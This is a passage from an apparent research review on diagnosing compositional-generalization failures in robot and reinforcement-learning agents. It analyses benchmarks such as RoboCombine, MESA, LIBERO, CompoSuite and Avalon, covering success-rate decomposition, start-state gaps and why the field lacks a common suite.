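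All the runs should include the same number of operations, and the researchers should publish the model's success rate on composed problems before RL, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. They should also test new pairs separately from longer chains. This would be a small project, since each RL run by Krishnamurthy and colleagues took two to three hours on at most four GPUs.

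## Finding out why a composed task fails

An agent that fails a composed task may be bad at one of the parts, or good at every part but unable to combine them. Yuan and colleagues could tell these cases apart by examining the solutions their language model wrote. A robot policy usually leaves no written reasoning, and its success rate on composed tasks doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

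Suppose two robots have to open a drawer and then put a cup in it, and both succeed in 36% of attempts. Robot A succeeds at each subtask alone in 60% of attempts, so we would expect about 36% on the full task. Robot B opens the drawer in 90% of attempts and puts a cup in an open drawer in 80%, so we would expect about 72%. Robot A needs more practice at the subtasks, but that practice would probably help robot B little.

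### What the parts predict

If success at one subtask doesn't change the chance of success at the next, the chance of completing a whole chain is the product of the chances for its parts:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

For robot B this gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, twice its actual score. In 50 attempts we would expect about 36 successes, but it would have only 18, too few to explain by chance.

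Dependence between subtasks can't explain robot B's score of 36%, although real subtasks are rarely independent. An awkwardly placed drawer, for instance, may make both steps fail in the same attempt. But if the robot still failed at the drawer in 10% of attempts and at the cup in 20%, at most 30% of attempts would contain a failure, so it would complete at least 70%. At least one skill must therefore work less well in the composed task than it did alone. The robot may start the second subtask from an unfamiliar position, run out of time or misread the longer instruction.

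In Wilcox and colleagues' published results, the robot policy π0.5 put a fish in a pan in 72% of attempts and garlic in a pan in 78%. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 56% for doing both. When instructed to put the fish and the garlic in the pan, the policy failed all 50 times.

The prediction is only as accurate as the success rates used to make it. If researchers test the parts on an empty table and the composed task on a crowded one, a lower success rate than predicted may be due to the crowding. They should test each part in the scene of the composed task, from the part's usual starting position and with enough time to finish.

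### The generalization gap

A more common measure compares performance on training tasks with performance on new ones. Kirk and colleagues give the definition from supervised learning, where the generalization gap of a model $\phi$ is its average error $\mathcal{L}$ on the test data minus its average error on the training data:

$$\text{GenGap}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\mathcal{L}(\phi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\mathcal{L}(\phi)]$$

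For an agent scored by success rate, the generalization gap is its success rate on training tasks minus its success rate on new tasks. Comparing gaps helps when two benchmarks differ too much in difficulty for their raw scores to be comparable.

The gap is misleading on its own because an agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. On the single-arm tasks of Wilcox and colleagues, a policy trained from scratch succeeded in 1.6% of attempts at familiar tasks and 0.3% at new compositions, a gap of 1.3 points. π0.5 scored 62.8% and 46.7%, a gap of 16.1 points. Ranking by gap would put the policy trained from scratch first, even though it rarely succeeds. A method can also shrink its gap by doing worse on the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap only alongside test performance.

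They add that the test set may be harder than the training set, and with sequences of subtasks it nearly always is. Robot B averages 85% on its two separate subtasks. Even if it combined them perfectly, it would score 72%, the product of the two success rates, which is 13 points lower. For sequences, that product is a better baseline than the average.

### RoboCombine

Zhang and colleagues built RoboCombine, released in October 2026, to show where in a sequence a robot fails. Its policies learn by imitation, without reward, like the other robot policies in this section. They train on demonstrations of 50 atomic tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated suite for two-armed robots. Each demonstration shows one task, such as putting a computer mouse on a pad or turning a switch.

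The test consists of 19 ordered pairs of these tasks, with instructions of the form "do this, then that". In 15 pairs the robot moves or arranges objects twice, and in four it places an object and then turns a switch. No demonstration contains a complete pair. Each policy gets 20 attempts per pair, or 380 in all, and the suite records four numbers:

- the success rate on the first subtask
- the success rate on the second subtask
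- ordered success, the share of attempts that complete both in the right order
- transition conversion, the share of attempts with a completed first subtask that go on to ordered success

Ordered success is the first-subtask rate multiplied by transition conversion. A policy that completes the first subtask in 90% of attempts and converts 10% of those has the same ordered success, 9%, as one that completes it in 10% and converts 90%. Transition conversion therefore distinguishes failure on the first subtask from failure at the transition.

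The robot runs on three components that researchers can replace separately. A language model turns the instruction into a plan, which is a list of known subtasks. The policy receives one subtask at a time and moves the arms. A small network looks at the camera image and estimates how far the current subtask has progressed, and when its estimate passes a threshold, it sends a switching signal and the policy gets the next subtask. Zhang and colleagues replace these components in order:

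| Mode | Plan | Switching signal | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | From the language model | From the network | Original |
| Ordered | Correct | From the network | Original |
| Oracle | Correct | Correct | Original |
| Enhanced | Correct | Correct | Improved |

Each row differs from the one above in a single component, so a rise in ordered success between two rows shows how much the fault in that component was lowering it. The simulator supplies the correct signal, because it detects when a subtask is complete.

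The next table shows success rates in percent for four policies. The single-task rates are averages over all 50 tasks and come from other papers. In the last column, each policy received the whole instruction at once, without any plan or switching signal.

| Policy | Single tasks | Pairs, oracle mode | Pairs, ordered mode | Pairs, whole instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
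| FastWAM | 91.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Success on single tasks is a poor guide to which policy will do best on pairs. FastWAM has the best average on single tasks, but it succeeds on only 6.1% of pair trials, less than a third of Motus's rate. Of its 23 successes on pairs, 15 came from one combination, putting a cup on a coaster and then a fan on a pad.

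For 18 of the 19 pairs, we can match both subtasks to Motus's published success rates. Multiplying the two rates predicts how often Motus would complete each pair if the subtasks were independent. These predictions average about 77%, but Motus completed only about 20% of attempts at those pairs in oracle mode. The shortfall varies a lot. For a cup on a coaster followed by bread in a basket, the prediction is 90% and Motus succeeded 75% of the time. For a container on a plate followed by a fan on a pad, the prediction is 89% and Motus never succeeded.

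Even with a correct plan and a correct switching signal, Motus failed four times out of five, so these failures come from how the policy carries out the subtasks. A faulty switching signal is not the main reason, since supplying the correct one raised Motus's score from 17.4% to 19.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The size of each improvement depends on the other components, however. Suppose a planner is right half the time and the policy carries out 10% of correct plans. Replacing the planner's output with correct plans raises success from 5% to 10%. If the policy carried out 90% of correct plans, the same replacement would raise success from 45% to 90%. The switching signal may therefore matter much more with a better policy, so researchers should repeat the replacements whenever one component improves.

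### Training on whole sequences

A designer might avoid the planner and the switching signal by training the policy on demonstrations of complete sequences. Zhang and colleagues tested this by further training an atomic-task policy on a mixture of atomic tasks and some composed ones. Ordered success was 40.0% on the sequences in the training data, 15.0% on new sequences that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% on sequences with no overlap.

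Differences in difficulty between the three sets could produce such a decline, but a related experiment on a physical robot makes that unlikely. The robot attempted 13 sequences of two to five subtasks, five times each, and earned partial credit for each step. One version of π0.5 trained on four of the sequences. Another trained only on separate subtasks and received them one at a time, with the correct plan and a learned switching signal. These are their average scores, where 1 means a completed sequence:

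| Sequences | Policy trained on whole sequences | Policy given one subtask at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to train the first policy | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| New, with some overlap | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| New, with no overlap | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The sequences without overlap were the easiest for the policy that took one subtask at a time, so their difficulty doesn't explain why the other policy did so badly on them. Partial credit favors the policy with an external switch, because it rewards moving on to the next subtask, which the switch does for the policy. But this can hardly account for the difference between 0.05 and 0.77.

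Some of the language models in the previous section did generalize after practising a few combinations. Those models learned from reward on thousands of composed problems, whereas the robot policy learned by copying only a handful of sequences. Either difference might explain why the robot policy did worse.

### The start-state gap

Demonstrations of an atomic task usually begin with the robot's arms in a standard position. In a sequence, only the first subtask begins like that. After the robot puts a fan on a pad, its hand is next to the fan and the pad is no longer empty. The next subtask has to start from this handoff state, which may be unlike anything in the policy's training data. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch the start-state gap.

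The same skill can work after one subtask and fail after another. Motus turned a switch in 84% of attempts when that was the whole task. In oracle mode, it completed 7 of 20 attempts at putting bread in a basket and then turning the switch. When the first subtask involved a container, a fan or a phone instead, it failed all 60 attempts.

To close the gap, Zhang and colleagues widened the range of starting positions in training. They collected states from the last part of successful demonstrations, where the arms and objects are in positions typical of a finished subtask. They kept the states from which another skill was still possible, recorded demonstrations of that skill starting there, and mixed these in equal parts with the ordinary demonstrations. Every demonstration still showed a single subtask.

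They compared this with two alternatives. One changed the starting positions at random. The other left the training alone and moved the robot's arms back to the standard position between subtasks, without touching the objects. All the runs used a version of π0.5, not the stronger Motus, and had the correct plan and switching signal. The counts for the first subtask follow from the published rates:

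| Method | First subtask completed, of 380 | Both completed | Transition conversion | Ordered success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 133 | 10 | 7.5% | 2.63% |
| Random starting positions | 128 | 16 | 12.5% | 4.21% |
| Arms moved back between subtasks | 121 | 36 | 29.8% | 9.47% |
| Starting positions from demonstrations | 173 | 69 | 39.9% | 18.16% |

Moving the arms back roughly quadrupled transition conversion, so arm position accounts for much of the gap. Random variation helped little, probably because many of those positions would never occur at the end of a real subtask. Positions taken from demonstrations worked best, and the policy completed at least one attempt on 17 of the 19 pairs, compared with 8 for the original.

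The policy also completed the first subtask more often, 173 times instead of 133, so part of that last improvement has nothing to do with handoffs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that increase. Moving the arms back can't affect the first subtask, so the difference between 133 and 121 roughly indicates how much these counts vary by chance.

The table also shows that most of the original π0.5's failures came before any transition, which complicates Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that failures concentrate there. In 247 of its 370 failed attempts, the model never completed the first subtask. The start-state gap also causes a large loss, but only after that point. The model completed the first subtask in 35% of attempts, while published success rates for the same subtasks on their own average about 80%. Those rates may come from a differently trained version of π0.5, and the composed scenes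 contain extra objects. Testing this version on the first subtask alone, with and without the extra objects, would show which of these differences matters.

Comparing policies by transition conversion also requires care, because each policy's figure covers only the attempts in which it completed the first subtask. A weak policy may complete it only in easy layouts, where the second subtask is also easy. A better policy also completes it in harder layouts, which may lower its conversion. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting every policy's second subtask from the same saved set of handoff states.

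### When the plan is at fault

The instructions in RoboCombine nearly spell out the plan. *RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that leave more to the planner, such as moving a box of jello from a drawer to a cupboard. It has 10 atomic and 12 composed tasks, and many variants that change the lighting, the camera position, or the color, texture and size of objects. Its four training sets range from demonstrations of atomic tasks alone to a mixture that includes four of the composed tasks and their variants.

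With the largest training set, a policy called RVT-2 completed 39.5% of the composed tasks when a rule-based planner chose each subtask, but only 1.3% when the planner was built on a vision-language model. Since the policy was the same, nearly all of the difference comes from the planner and its connection to the policy. When Chen and colleagues tested the learned planner separately on recorded images from composed tasks, it chose the right subtask only 30.5% of the time, and a planner that is wrong that often will rarely get through a whole sequence.

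The rule-based planner used annotated boundaries between subtasks, so its 39.5% success rate estimates what the policy could do with nearly perfect guidance. A better planner alone would therefore leave more than half of the tasks unsolved.

*TGPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly evaluated planning separately from execution, but with a planner trained by reward. The planner is a language model that divides a household task into subgoals. It receives a reward only if a conventional planning program can reach every subgoal, and the reward is larger the better the resulting plan fulfills the instruction. On 10 tasks that recombine skills from demonstrations, a program confirmed that 90% of the plans were feasible. The complete system, which used an imitation-trained policy for the difficult movements, had a task completion rate of only 36%.

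Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the imitation-trained policy. That is plausible, but a feasible plan can still be wrong. For example, a robot asked to put a cup in the sink could have a feasible plan for putting it in the cupboard. Running the policy on plans that people had checked for correctness would separate the effect of wrong plans from that of bad execution.

### MESA and its five test suites

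RoboCombine locates a fault within a sequence. MESA, which Wilcox and colleagues released in November 2026, instead varies what is new about the task. Every policy trains on the same demonstrations and then takes five tests. These are the tests for a single arm, with π0.5's success rates:

| Suite | What is new | Tasks | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Only the layout and the other objects on the table | 70 | 62.8% |
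| Spatial | Target objects lie on the half of the table not used in training | 10 | 68.6% |
| Instance | A different example of a familiar object, such as another peach | 20 | 55.4% |
| Composite | New compositions of familiar subtasks | 20 | 46.7% |
| Category | A kind of object not in the training demonstrations | 20 | 26.4% |

A second version for two arms has the same five suites. Wilcox and colleagues tested each trained policy 50 times per task, using the same starting layouts for every policy. π0.5 was the best of the trained models on average in both versions.

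π0.5 does worse when objects lie in an unfamiliar place. It appears to do better in the last column because the 10 spatial tasks are easy. On the same 10 tasks with objects in familiar places, it succeeds in 73.0% of attempts, so the new positions lower its success rate by 4.4 points. The 20 instance tasks also have exact counterparts among the familiar tasks, where π0.5 averages 64.7%, so new examples of familiar objects lower its success rate by 9.3 points.

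The composite suite has no such counterparts, and the drop from 62.8% to 46.7% therefore mixes the effect of new combinations with differences in difficulty. The Wilson intervals for the two scores don't overlap, so the drop isn't luck in the attempts, but that doesn't make it purely compositional. Sorting the published results by kind of task gives a fairer comparison:

| Kind of task | Familiar tasks | New compositions |
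|---|---|---|
| Put one object somewhere | 71.0% (41 tasks) | 69.5% (8 tasks) |
| Open a container and put an object in it | 54.1% (17 tasks) | 57.0% (4 tasks) |
| Put an object in a container and close it | 47.0% (12 tasks) | none |
| Open a container, put an object in it and close it | none | 33.0% (4 tasks) |
| Put two objects somewhere | none | 4.5% (4 tasks) |
| All tasks | 62.8% (70 tasks) | 46.7% (20 tasks) |

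π0.5 performed almost as well when it had to pair an object with a new destination, as long as the task's structure was familiar. The whole drop comes from the eight tasks whose structure was longer than any in training. The top two rows cover only 8 and 4 tasks, so a small loss could go unnoticed, but a 16-point drop on every kind of task looks unlikely.

Even the longer tasks don't all show a failure to compose. In training, π0.5 learned to open the top drawer and put a carrot in it, and to put other objects in that drawer and close it. It succeeds at the first task in 64% of attempts and the second in 60%. If it closes the drawer at least 60% of the time after placing an object, and closing is independent of the earlier steps, it should complete all three steps in 38% to 64% of attempts. It did so in 46%. Similar estimates for the middle drawer and the box also include the observed scores,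 so weak skills are enough to explain those three results. They don't explain the microwave result, where the same reasoning gives a success rate of at least 22% but π0.5 succeeded only once in 50 attempts.

The policy clearly fails to compose when it has to put two objects in the same place, as in the fish and garlic example. Every training demonstration of this kind ends after one object, so the policy may have learned to stop there. Yuan and colleagues' language model seems to have similarly learned to stop after one function, from solutions that each applied only one.

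### Completing the wrong task

A robot that puts the apple on the tray when it should have put it in the box has moved well and misunderstood the instruction, or ignored it. A success rate counts this the same as dropping the apple. Wilcox and colleagues therefore put several objects and destinations in every scene, so that many tasks are possible, and record whether a failed attempt completed one of the others. The language-following rate is

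$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

where $S$ is the share of attempts that complete the instructed task and $D$ is the share that complete a different one. From the published values of $S$ and $L$ we can work out what π0.5 did in the remaining attempts:

| Suite | Instructed task | Different task | No task | Language-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8% | 8.9% | 28.3% | 87.6% |
| Composite | 46.7% | 10.6% | 42.7% | 81.5% |
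| Category | 26.4% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 44.1% |

With new categories of object, π0.5 completed a wrong task more often than the right one, so recognition is a large part of the problem. With new compositions, it completed wrong tasks only slightly more often than usual, and in most of the extra failures it completed no task at all. Those failures are ambiguous because the measure ignores partial completion. The robot may have gone for either the right object or the wrong one and then dropped it.

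Like the generalization gap, the language-following rate means little without $S$. A policy that completes only one task in a thousand attempts has a rate of 100% if that task happens to be the right one.

Suites with fewer distractions can hide this kind of error or make it almost inevitable. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, robots pick up a cube in one of four colors and put it on a plate in one of four colors. The demonstrations cover only the four pairs with matching colors. A fully fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in every attempt at those pairs but in only 8.4% of attempts at the other 12. On a physical robot, it picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

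The paper calls this a vision shortcut: the policy acts on what it sees instead of on the instruction. The shortcut always works in the training data, because a blue cube always goes on a blue plate. The split therefore gives the policy no reason to follow the instruction, just as training on friction and gravity one at a time gives an agent no evidence that both can vary together. Giving the original type of policy one subtask at a time raised success on new pairs only to 25.7%. The researchers then used the existing demonstrations of each separate skill to train the policy to respond to instructions for the missing pairs, and success rose to 84.2%. This indicates that the original policy failed largely because it didn't follow the instruction.

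### Agreement with physical robots

A diagnosis in simulation is more useful if policies rank in the same order on real robots. Wilcox and colleagues compared their simulation rankings with those from RoboArena, where people at many sites watch two policies attempt the same task and choose the better one without knowing which is which. RoboArena turns these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

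| Method | RoboArena rating | MESA, one arm | MESA, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1594 | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| π0-FAST | 1564 | 35.3% | 39.4% |
| PG-FM | 1527 | 22.8% | 30.4% |
| π0 | 1449 | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| PG-Bin | 771 | none | 18.3% |

The two-armed order matches RoboArena's exactly, and in the single-arm order only PG-FM and π0 swap places. That is encouraging, but five closely related methods are a small sample. The comparison is also between training methods rather than particular policies, since the RoboArena policies learned from real recordings and the MESA policies from simulated ones. When Wilcox and colleagues ran three policies trained on real recordings directly in MESA, the policies completed even intermediate subtasks in less than 2% of attempts, too few for a ranking. And because RoboArena measures general quality, its agreement with MESA's average doesn't establish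 whether the composite suite predicts how well a real robot will recombine its skills.

### What reinforcement learning can use

The scores above come from policies trained to copy demonstrations, and there is no reason to expect the same scores from agents that learn from reward. An imitation policy trains mostly on states that a competent demonstrator passes through. An RL agent also trains on states that result from its own mistakes, so it may handle an unusual handoff state better. It may also do worse if every training attempt starts from the same position and it soon stops making mistakes.

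Most of the measures need only a record of what happened in each attempt, so researchers can calculate the independence prediction, ordered success, transition conversion and the generalization gap for any agent that carries out subtasks in sequence. They can also calculate the language-following rate for an agent that receives a task descriptor instead of an instruction, as long as the scene allows other tasks and the simulator can detect them. They can replace the plan, the switching signal or the policy in any agent that has these as separate components. A single network that does everything has no such components, but researchers can still start it from a saved handoff state.

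Wider starting positions are even easier to provide in RL than in imitation learning, because the simulator can start a training attempt from any saved state and the agent learns from the reward what to do there, without new demonstrations. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead train each of their racing car's policies to finish its segment in a position from which the next policy can continue. A benchmark could test both approaches by reporting how often a skill succeeds from its usual starting states, from the handoff states its own agent produces, and from those of a reference agent. If a skill does badly only from its own agent's handoff states, the preceding skill is leaving the scene in a bad condition. If it also does badly from the reference agent's, the skill is too sensitive to where it starts.

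Functional composition needs different measures. CompoSuite's tasks have no handoff, and "using a Panda arm" has no success rate of its own to multiply. But researchers could use the suite's staged reward to record how far each attempt got, which would distinguish an agent that reaches the plate but can't grip it from one that lifts the plate and hits the wall. If an agent can't get the plate over the wall, but can grip the same plate with the same arm when there is no wall and can get a box over the wall, the likely fault is in combining the plate with the wall.

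## Why no suite has become the common one

Researchers could apply most of these measures to existing, free suites, but they rarely choose the same suite, and those who do often divide its tasks differently. Heavy computing requirements, abandoned software, uninformative scores, the rewards for publishing something new, or a change in what the field studies may explain this. The histories of particular suites support some of these explanations better than others.

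### Same suite, different split

These papers from 2024 and 2025 report results on CompoSuite or OGBench:

| Paper | Suite | Training and test tasks | Published split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussing and colleagues | CompoSuite | 224 and 32, or 56 and 63 | Yes, their own |
| *A Large Recurrent Action Model* | CompoSuite | 240 and 16 | No |
| Pham and colleagues, main experiment | CompoSuite, one arm | 14 and 32 | No |
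| Pham and colleagues, varying the number of tasks | CompoSuite | 56 to 224, and 32 | Yes |
| *Temporal Representation Alignment* | OGBench | Short recorded pieces, and the longer tasks they make up | Yes |

Several of CompoSuite's designers worked on two of the three CompoSuite papers. The third, *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, comes from outside that group. It is mainly about fast inference and uses CompoSuite as one of its sources of robot data. It withholds a whole pair of components, for good reason, but this means nobody can compare its result with those on the published lists.

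OGBench leaves less room for such choices because it supplies the training data as well as the tasks. A researcher who uses one of its "stitch" datasets of short trajectories also accepts its split. BabyAI leaves much more room because researchers can easily add to it, as Cao and colleagues did with their colored tiles.

A few papers show that researchers diverge in this way, but not how often. Counting citations would overstate use because papers also cite suites as related work, as *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* does with CompoSuite and four other compositional suites. Counting published results would miss groups that tried a suite and gave up. Recent suites have also had little time to gain users, so it is too early to call CraftFactory, a Minecraft suite from 2025, a failure.

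### Computing cost

CompoSuite's simplest baseline trains a separate agent on each task for 10 million steps. Training on all 256 tasks takes 2.56 billion steps for a single seed, and the agents still succeeded in only about 40% of attempts.

The time this takes depends on the simulator. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) presents a survival game that runs at about 7,000 steps per second. It reports that two popular Minecraft environments, MineRL and Malmo, run at fewer than 50 steps per second on one graphics processor. Running 2.56 billion steps would take more than 19 months at 50 steps per second, but a little over four days at 7,000. Training the networks adds to both figures, and a robot arm's physics may be slower to simulate than a game, but a fast simulator clearly makes an experiment of this size feasible for a university.

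Recorded data lets researchers train agents without running a simulator. Generating such data takes substantial resources, which may well have kept other groups away before Hussing and colleagues released their datasets. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* used these datasets, so the release brought in at least one new group, but that group still chose a new split.

Some newer methods need a lot of computation for other reasons. Pham and colleagues had all the recorded data but used only the 64 tasks with one arm, because their method has to generate so much artificial data. A faster simulator would hardly reduce that computation.

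### Avalon and its near-zero scores

Avalon is free, fast and designed for testing generalization, yet it has not become the common suite, which suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. The agent has to find food in a generated 3D world, and the reward is the same in every task, so the world determines which skill the agent needs. To test climbing, for instance, the generator puts food only where the agent must climb to reach it. Unlike Procgen, Avalon lets researchers individually set factors such as the width of a gap or the number of predators.

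Avalon has 16 basic tasks, such as jumping, throwing and building a bridge, and four composed tasks that require several of these skills. In one of its published protocols, an agent trains on the basic tasks alone and is tested on all 20. Albrecht and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 test worlds and had 32 people play them for about 215 hours in total. They scaled the scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and the average person gets 1.

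The best agent, trained for 500 million steps, scored 0.274 on the basic tasks and 0.042 on the composed ones. Three well-known algorithms, each trained for 50 million steps, scored between 0.016 and 0.027 on the composed tasks. These scores are too low to rank the algorithms with much confidence, and they don't show that the agents failed to compose skills. The strongest of the three scored 0.31 on jumping, 0.08 on building bridges and zero on throwing, so it would have done badly in a world that required all three skills, even if it had combined them perfectly.

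The low scores also weaken another finding, that agents trained only on basic tasks did at least as well on the composed tasks as agents trained on all 20. Because both groups scored close to zero, the comparison is only weak evidence against the experiments with language models, in which practice on some combinations helped a great deal.

Albrecht and colleagues planned to add more tasks, tool use and multiple agents to Avalon. According to an undated note on the project's web page, Imbue's *Avalon* (2022), their company (Imbue, then called Generally Intelligent) now focuses on agents in text-based environments, such as code editors and browsers, and is unlikely to develop many significant new features for Avalon. The note says this is partly because most RL algorithms struggled with the more complex and compositional tasks, which led the company toward agents that reason more explicitly.

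The designers moved on partly because of the near-zero scores, so poor maintenance was not an independent cause here. An open-source suite also keeps working for some time after its designers stop adding features. Poor maintenance does more harm when it makes old results impossible to reproduce, as happened with Meta-World.

### The suite that did become common

Robotics researchers have been willing to share a suite. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls LIBERO the de facto standard for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models. However, LIBERO's usual protocol doesn't test composition, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference.

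Zhou and colleagues found that policies could pass this test largely from memory. When they removed the bottle a policy had to pick up, the policy still reached for where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters. In another test, a policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

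High scores on LIBERO have also become easy to get. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports 96% for a policy with only 30,000 learned parameters. The best models now exceed 98%, so the suite can't rank them. Researchers probably keep using it partly because they can fill a new paper's results table with published scores. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) does this for LIBERO, and notes that the borrowed scores were measured under the protocols of their original papers.

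Several groups have built harder tests on top of LIBERO. Wilcox and colleagues object that these variants keep the original training data, which is easy to memorize. Models still get a range of scores on LIBERO-Plus, a variant that changes such things as the camera, lighting and layout, so Wilcox and colleagues go too far when they say that all current robot foundation models score near zero on the variants. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports success rates on LIBERO-Plus from 90.5% at the easiest of its five levels to 56.3% at the hardest. But a policy can cope with a new camera angle without recombining anything, so these scores don't help to measure composition.

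One of the tests in LIBERO-PRO comes closer, because it gives the policy a different task in a familiar scene. There the objection held for a time. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in only 0.75% of attempts. Then Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose reasoning model, on LIBERO by RL. Their model looks at camera images, reasons in text and chooses the next position of the robot's hand. It receives only a sparse reward and never sees a demonstration. On the new tasks it succeeded in 57.4% of attempts:

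| Test | π0.5, trained on demonstrations | Qwen3.8-27B, trained by RL |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Over 90% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, all four tests | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| The other three tests | 70.8% | 63.7% |

The last row follows from the two above it if all four tests count equally. π0.5 scores higher on the original LIBERO suite and on the three tests that move objects, restyle them or reword the instruction. The reasoning model has the higher average only because of the new tasks, where π0.5 almost never succeeds. A researcher who looked only at LIBERO would pick π0.5 and miss this weakness.

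Tang and colleagues took π0.5's scores from other papers, but a 57-point gap is far too large for small differences in protocol to explain. The result also suggests that designers shouldn't discard a test just because every current model fails it. This test could separate models once a different kind of model is evaluated on it.

Papers have begun to run even these variants differently. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tasks with one attempt each. *SimpleMemVLA* uses all of them, while *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* uses a 15% sample (1,506 tasks). At a success rate of 75%, the sample widens the margin of error from ±0.8 to ±2.2 percentage points. On LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues made 50 attempts per task, while *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports 20 and describes this as the official protocol. These differences matter much less than those between CompoSuite's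 splits, where choosing different training tasks can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### What a new suite brings its designers

Researchers get more credit for creating a new suite than for reporting another result on an old one. They also often publish a suite with a method of their own. Zhang and colleagues published RoboCombine with their technique for widening the range of starting positions, which addresses the failure that the suite measures. CompoSuite's modular agent is a variant of an architecture that some of the suite's designers had already published.

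This arrangement could produce suites that favour their designers' methods, but the published results give little sign of it. CompoSuite's modular agent lost to an ordinary network on several splits. The designers' own baseline also did poorly in *CraftFactory* (Hou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), where an agent crafts objects in Minecraft by dragging materials into slots with a mouse. The agent sees only the screen and learns by imitation from about 100 recorded examples for each kind of task. In one test, it has to drag a familiar item to a familiar slot in a pairing it hasn't practised. An existing method based on meta-learning succeeded in 25.5% of attempts, and the designers' baseline in 4.5%. On new recipes with three or more steps, none of the four methods exceeded 0.9%.

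Hou and colleagues had to adapt the three existing methods to their suite. They write that moving a method from one benchmark to another often fails, and that their versions may not perform at their best. The designers of every new suite have to adapt other people's methods in the same way, and readers can't tell whether a low score comes from the method or the adaptation.

The need to stand out also affects how designers describe earlier suites. Albrecht and colleagues list four properties and state that Avalon is the only benchmark with all of them. Hou and colleagues compare five suites on five properties, and only CraftFactory has all five. Wilcox and colleagues compare 18 suites, and only theirs combines training on many tasks, controlled tests of generalization and two-armed robots. These comparisons may all be accurate, but designers who choose the properties can nearly always find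 a set that no earlier suite has. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence that the field needed another suite.

A shared suite is less comfortable for researchers proposing a method because they don't choose the tasks, so the results can show readers where the method fails. *Temporal Representation Alignment* compares its method with five others on OGBench's stitch datasets. Its method came first on one medium-sized maze, with 60.7 to another method's 59.1. On a larger maze it scored 12.8, while two other methods scored more than 18. In a task with a ball, it scored 17.0 and the best method scored 24.5.

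### A moving subject

CompoSuite appeared when few people were working on functional composition in RL. In the same year, Mendez and Eaton wrote that RL research had "almost entirely overlooked" it until very recently. Much of robot learning then moved to pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction. CompoSuite can provide images, but its published results come from agents that start from random weights and take a list of numbers and a task descriptor as input.

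Even researchers with a closely related question may pass over CompoSuite. Wilcox and colleagues also test new combinations of familiar parts in simulated robot manipulation, yet CompoSuite isn't among the 17 earlier suites in their comparison. LIBERO came out at a better time. By their account, it takes little compute to train on and uses the kind of robot that pretrained models were already trained on. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, reports results on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and CALVIN, which can't be directly compared with those of an RL agent trained from scratch on CompoSuite.

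This explanation fits the most cases, including LIBERO's rise, Imbue's move to text and CompoSuite's small following. It doesn't explain why the few groups that use CompoSuite train on different tasks. A better explanation for that is that groups can choose their own split and face no penalty for choosing a new one.

The field may be moving back toward RL. Tang and colleagues used RL to train their model on suites that VLA researchers also use. Before this training, the model succeeded in only 1.6% of attempts on LIBERO, so they began with three of its four groups of tasks, where the model occasionally earned a reward. Training on those three groups alone raised its success rate on the fourth, which has longer tasks, from 0.4% to 39.0%. If other researchers do the same, models trained by RL could regularly be compared with VLAs on the same tasks. However, a reasoning model's pretraining data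 may already include some of the test combinations.

### The case against a single standard

Some researchers would not regard the lack of a common suite as a failure. Kirk and colleagues argue that zero-shot generalization is a class of problems, and that a single general measure of progress is unlikely to exist. They draw an analogy with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm beats another on average across all possible problems. A method that improves generalization in one setting may therefore harm it in another. They recommend benchmarks for specific problems, such as sparse rewards or visual distractions.

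LIBERO supports the case against a single ranking. Its ranking encouraged researchers to improve a number that policies could raise by memorizing, and scores above 90% were almost no evidence of how well policies would handle new tasks. Composition also takes forms that CompoSuite doesn't cover. *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines whether a robot that has learned a routine with the left arm first can do it with the right arm first, or with both at once. *RoboCoach* (2026) tests four new sequences, one of which combines table-setting and tea-making skills that the robot had practised separately. CompoSuite can't be used to test either kind of composition, because it has only single arms and each of its tasks has a single objective.

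The analogy with the theorem is limited, though, because the theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones with no regularity, while designers of robot suites care about a small family of tasks that share the same physics. Within such a family, one method can be better than another on nearly every task. Researchers could measure whether methods rank the same way across functional, temporal and logical composition, as Sun and colleagues did for language datasets.

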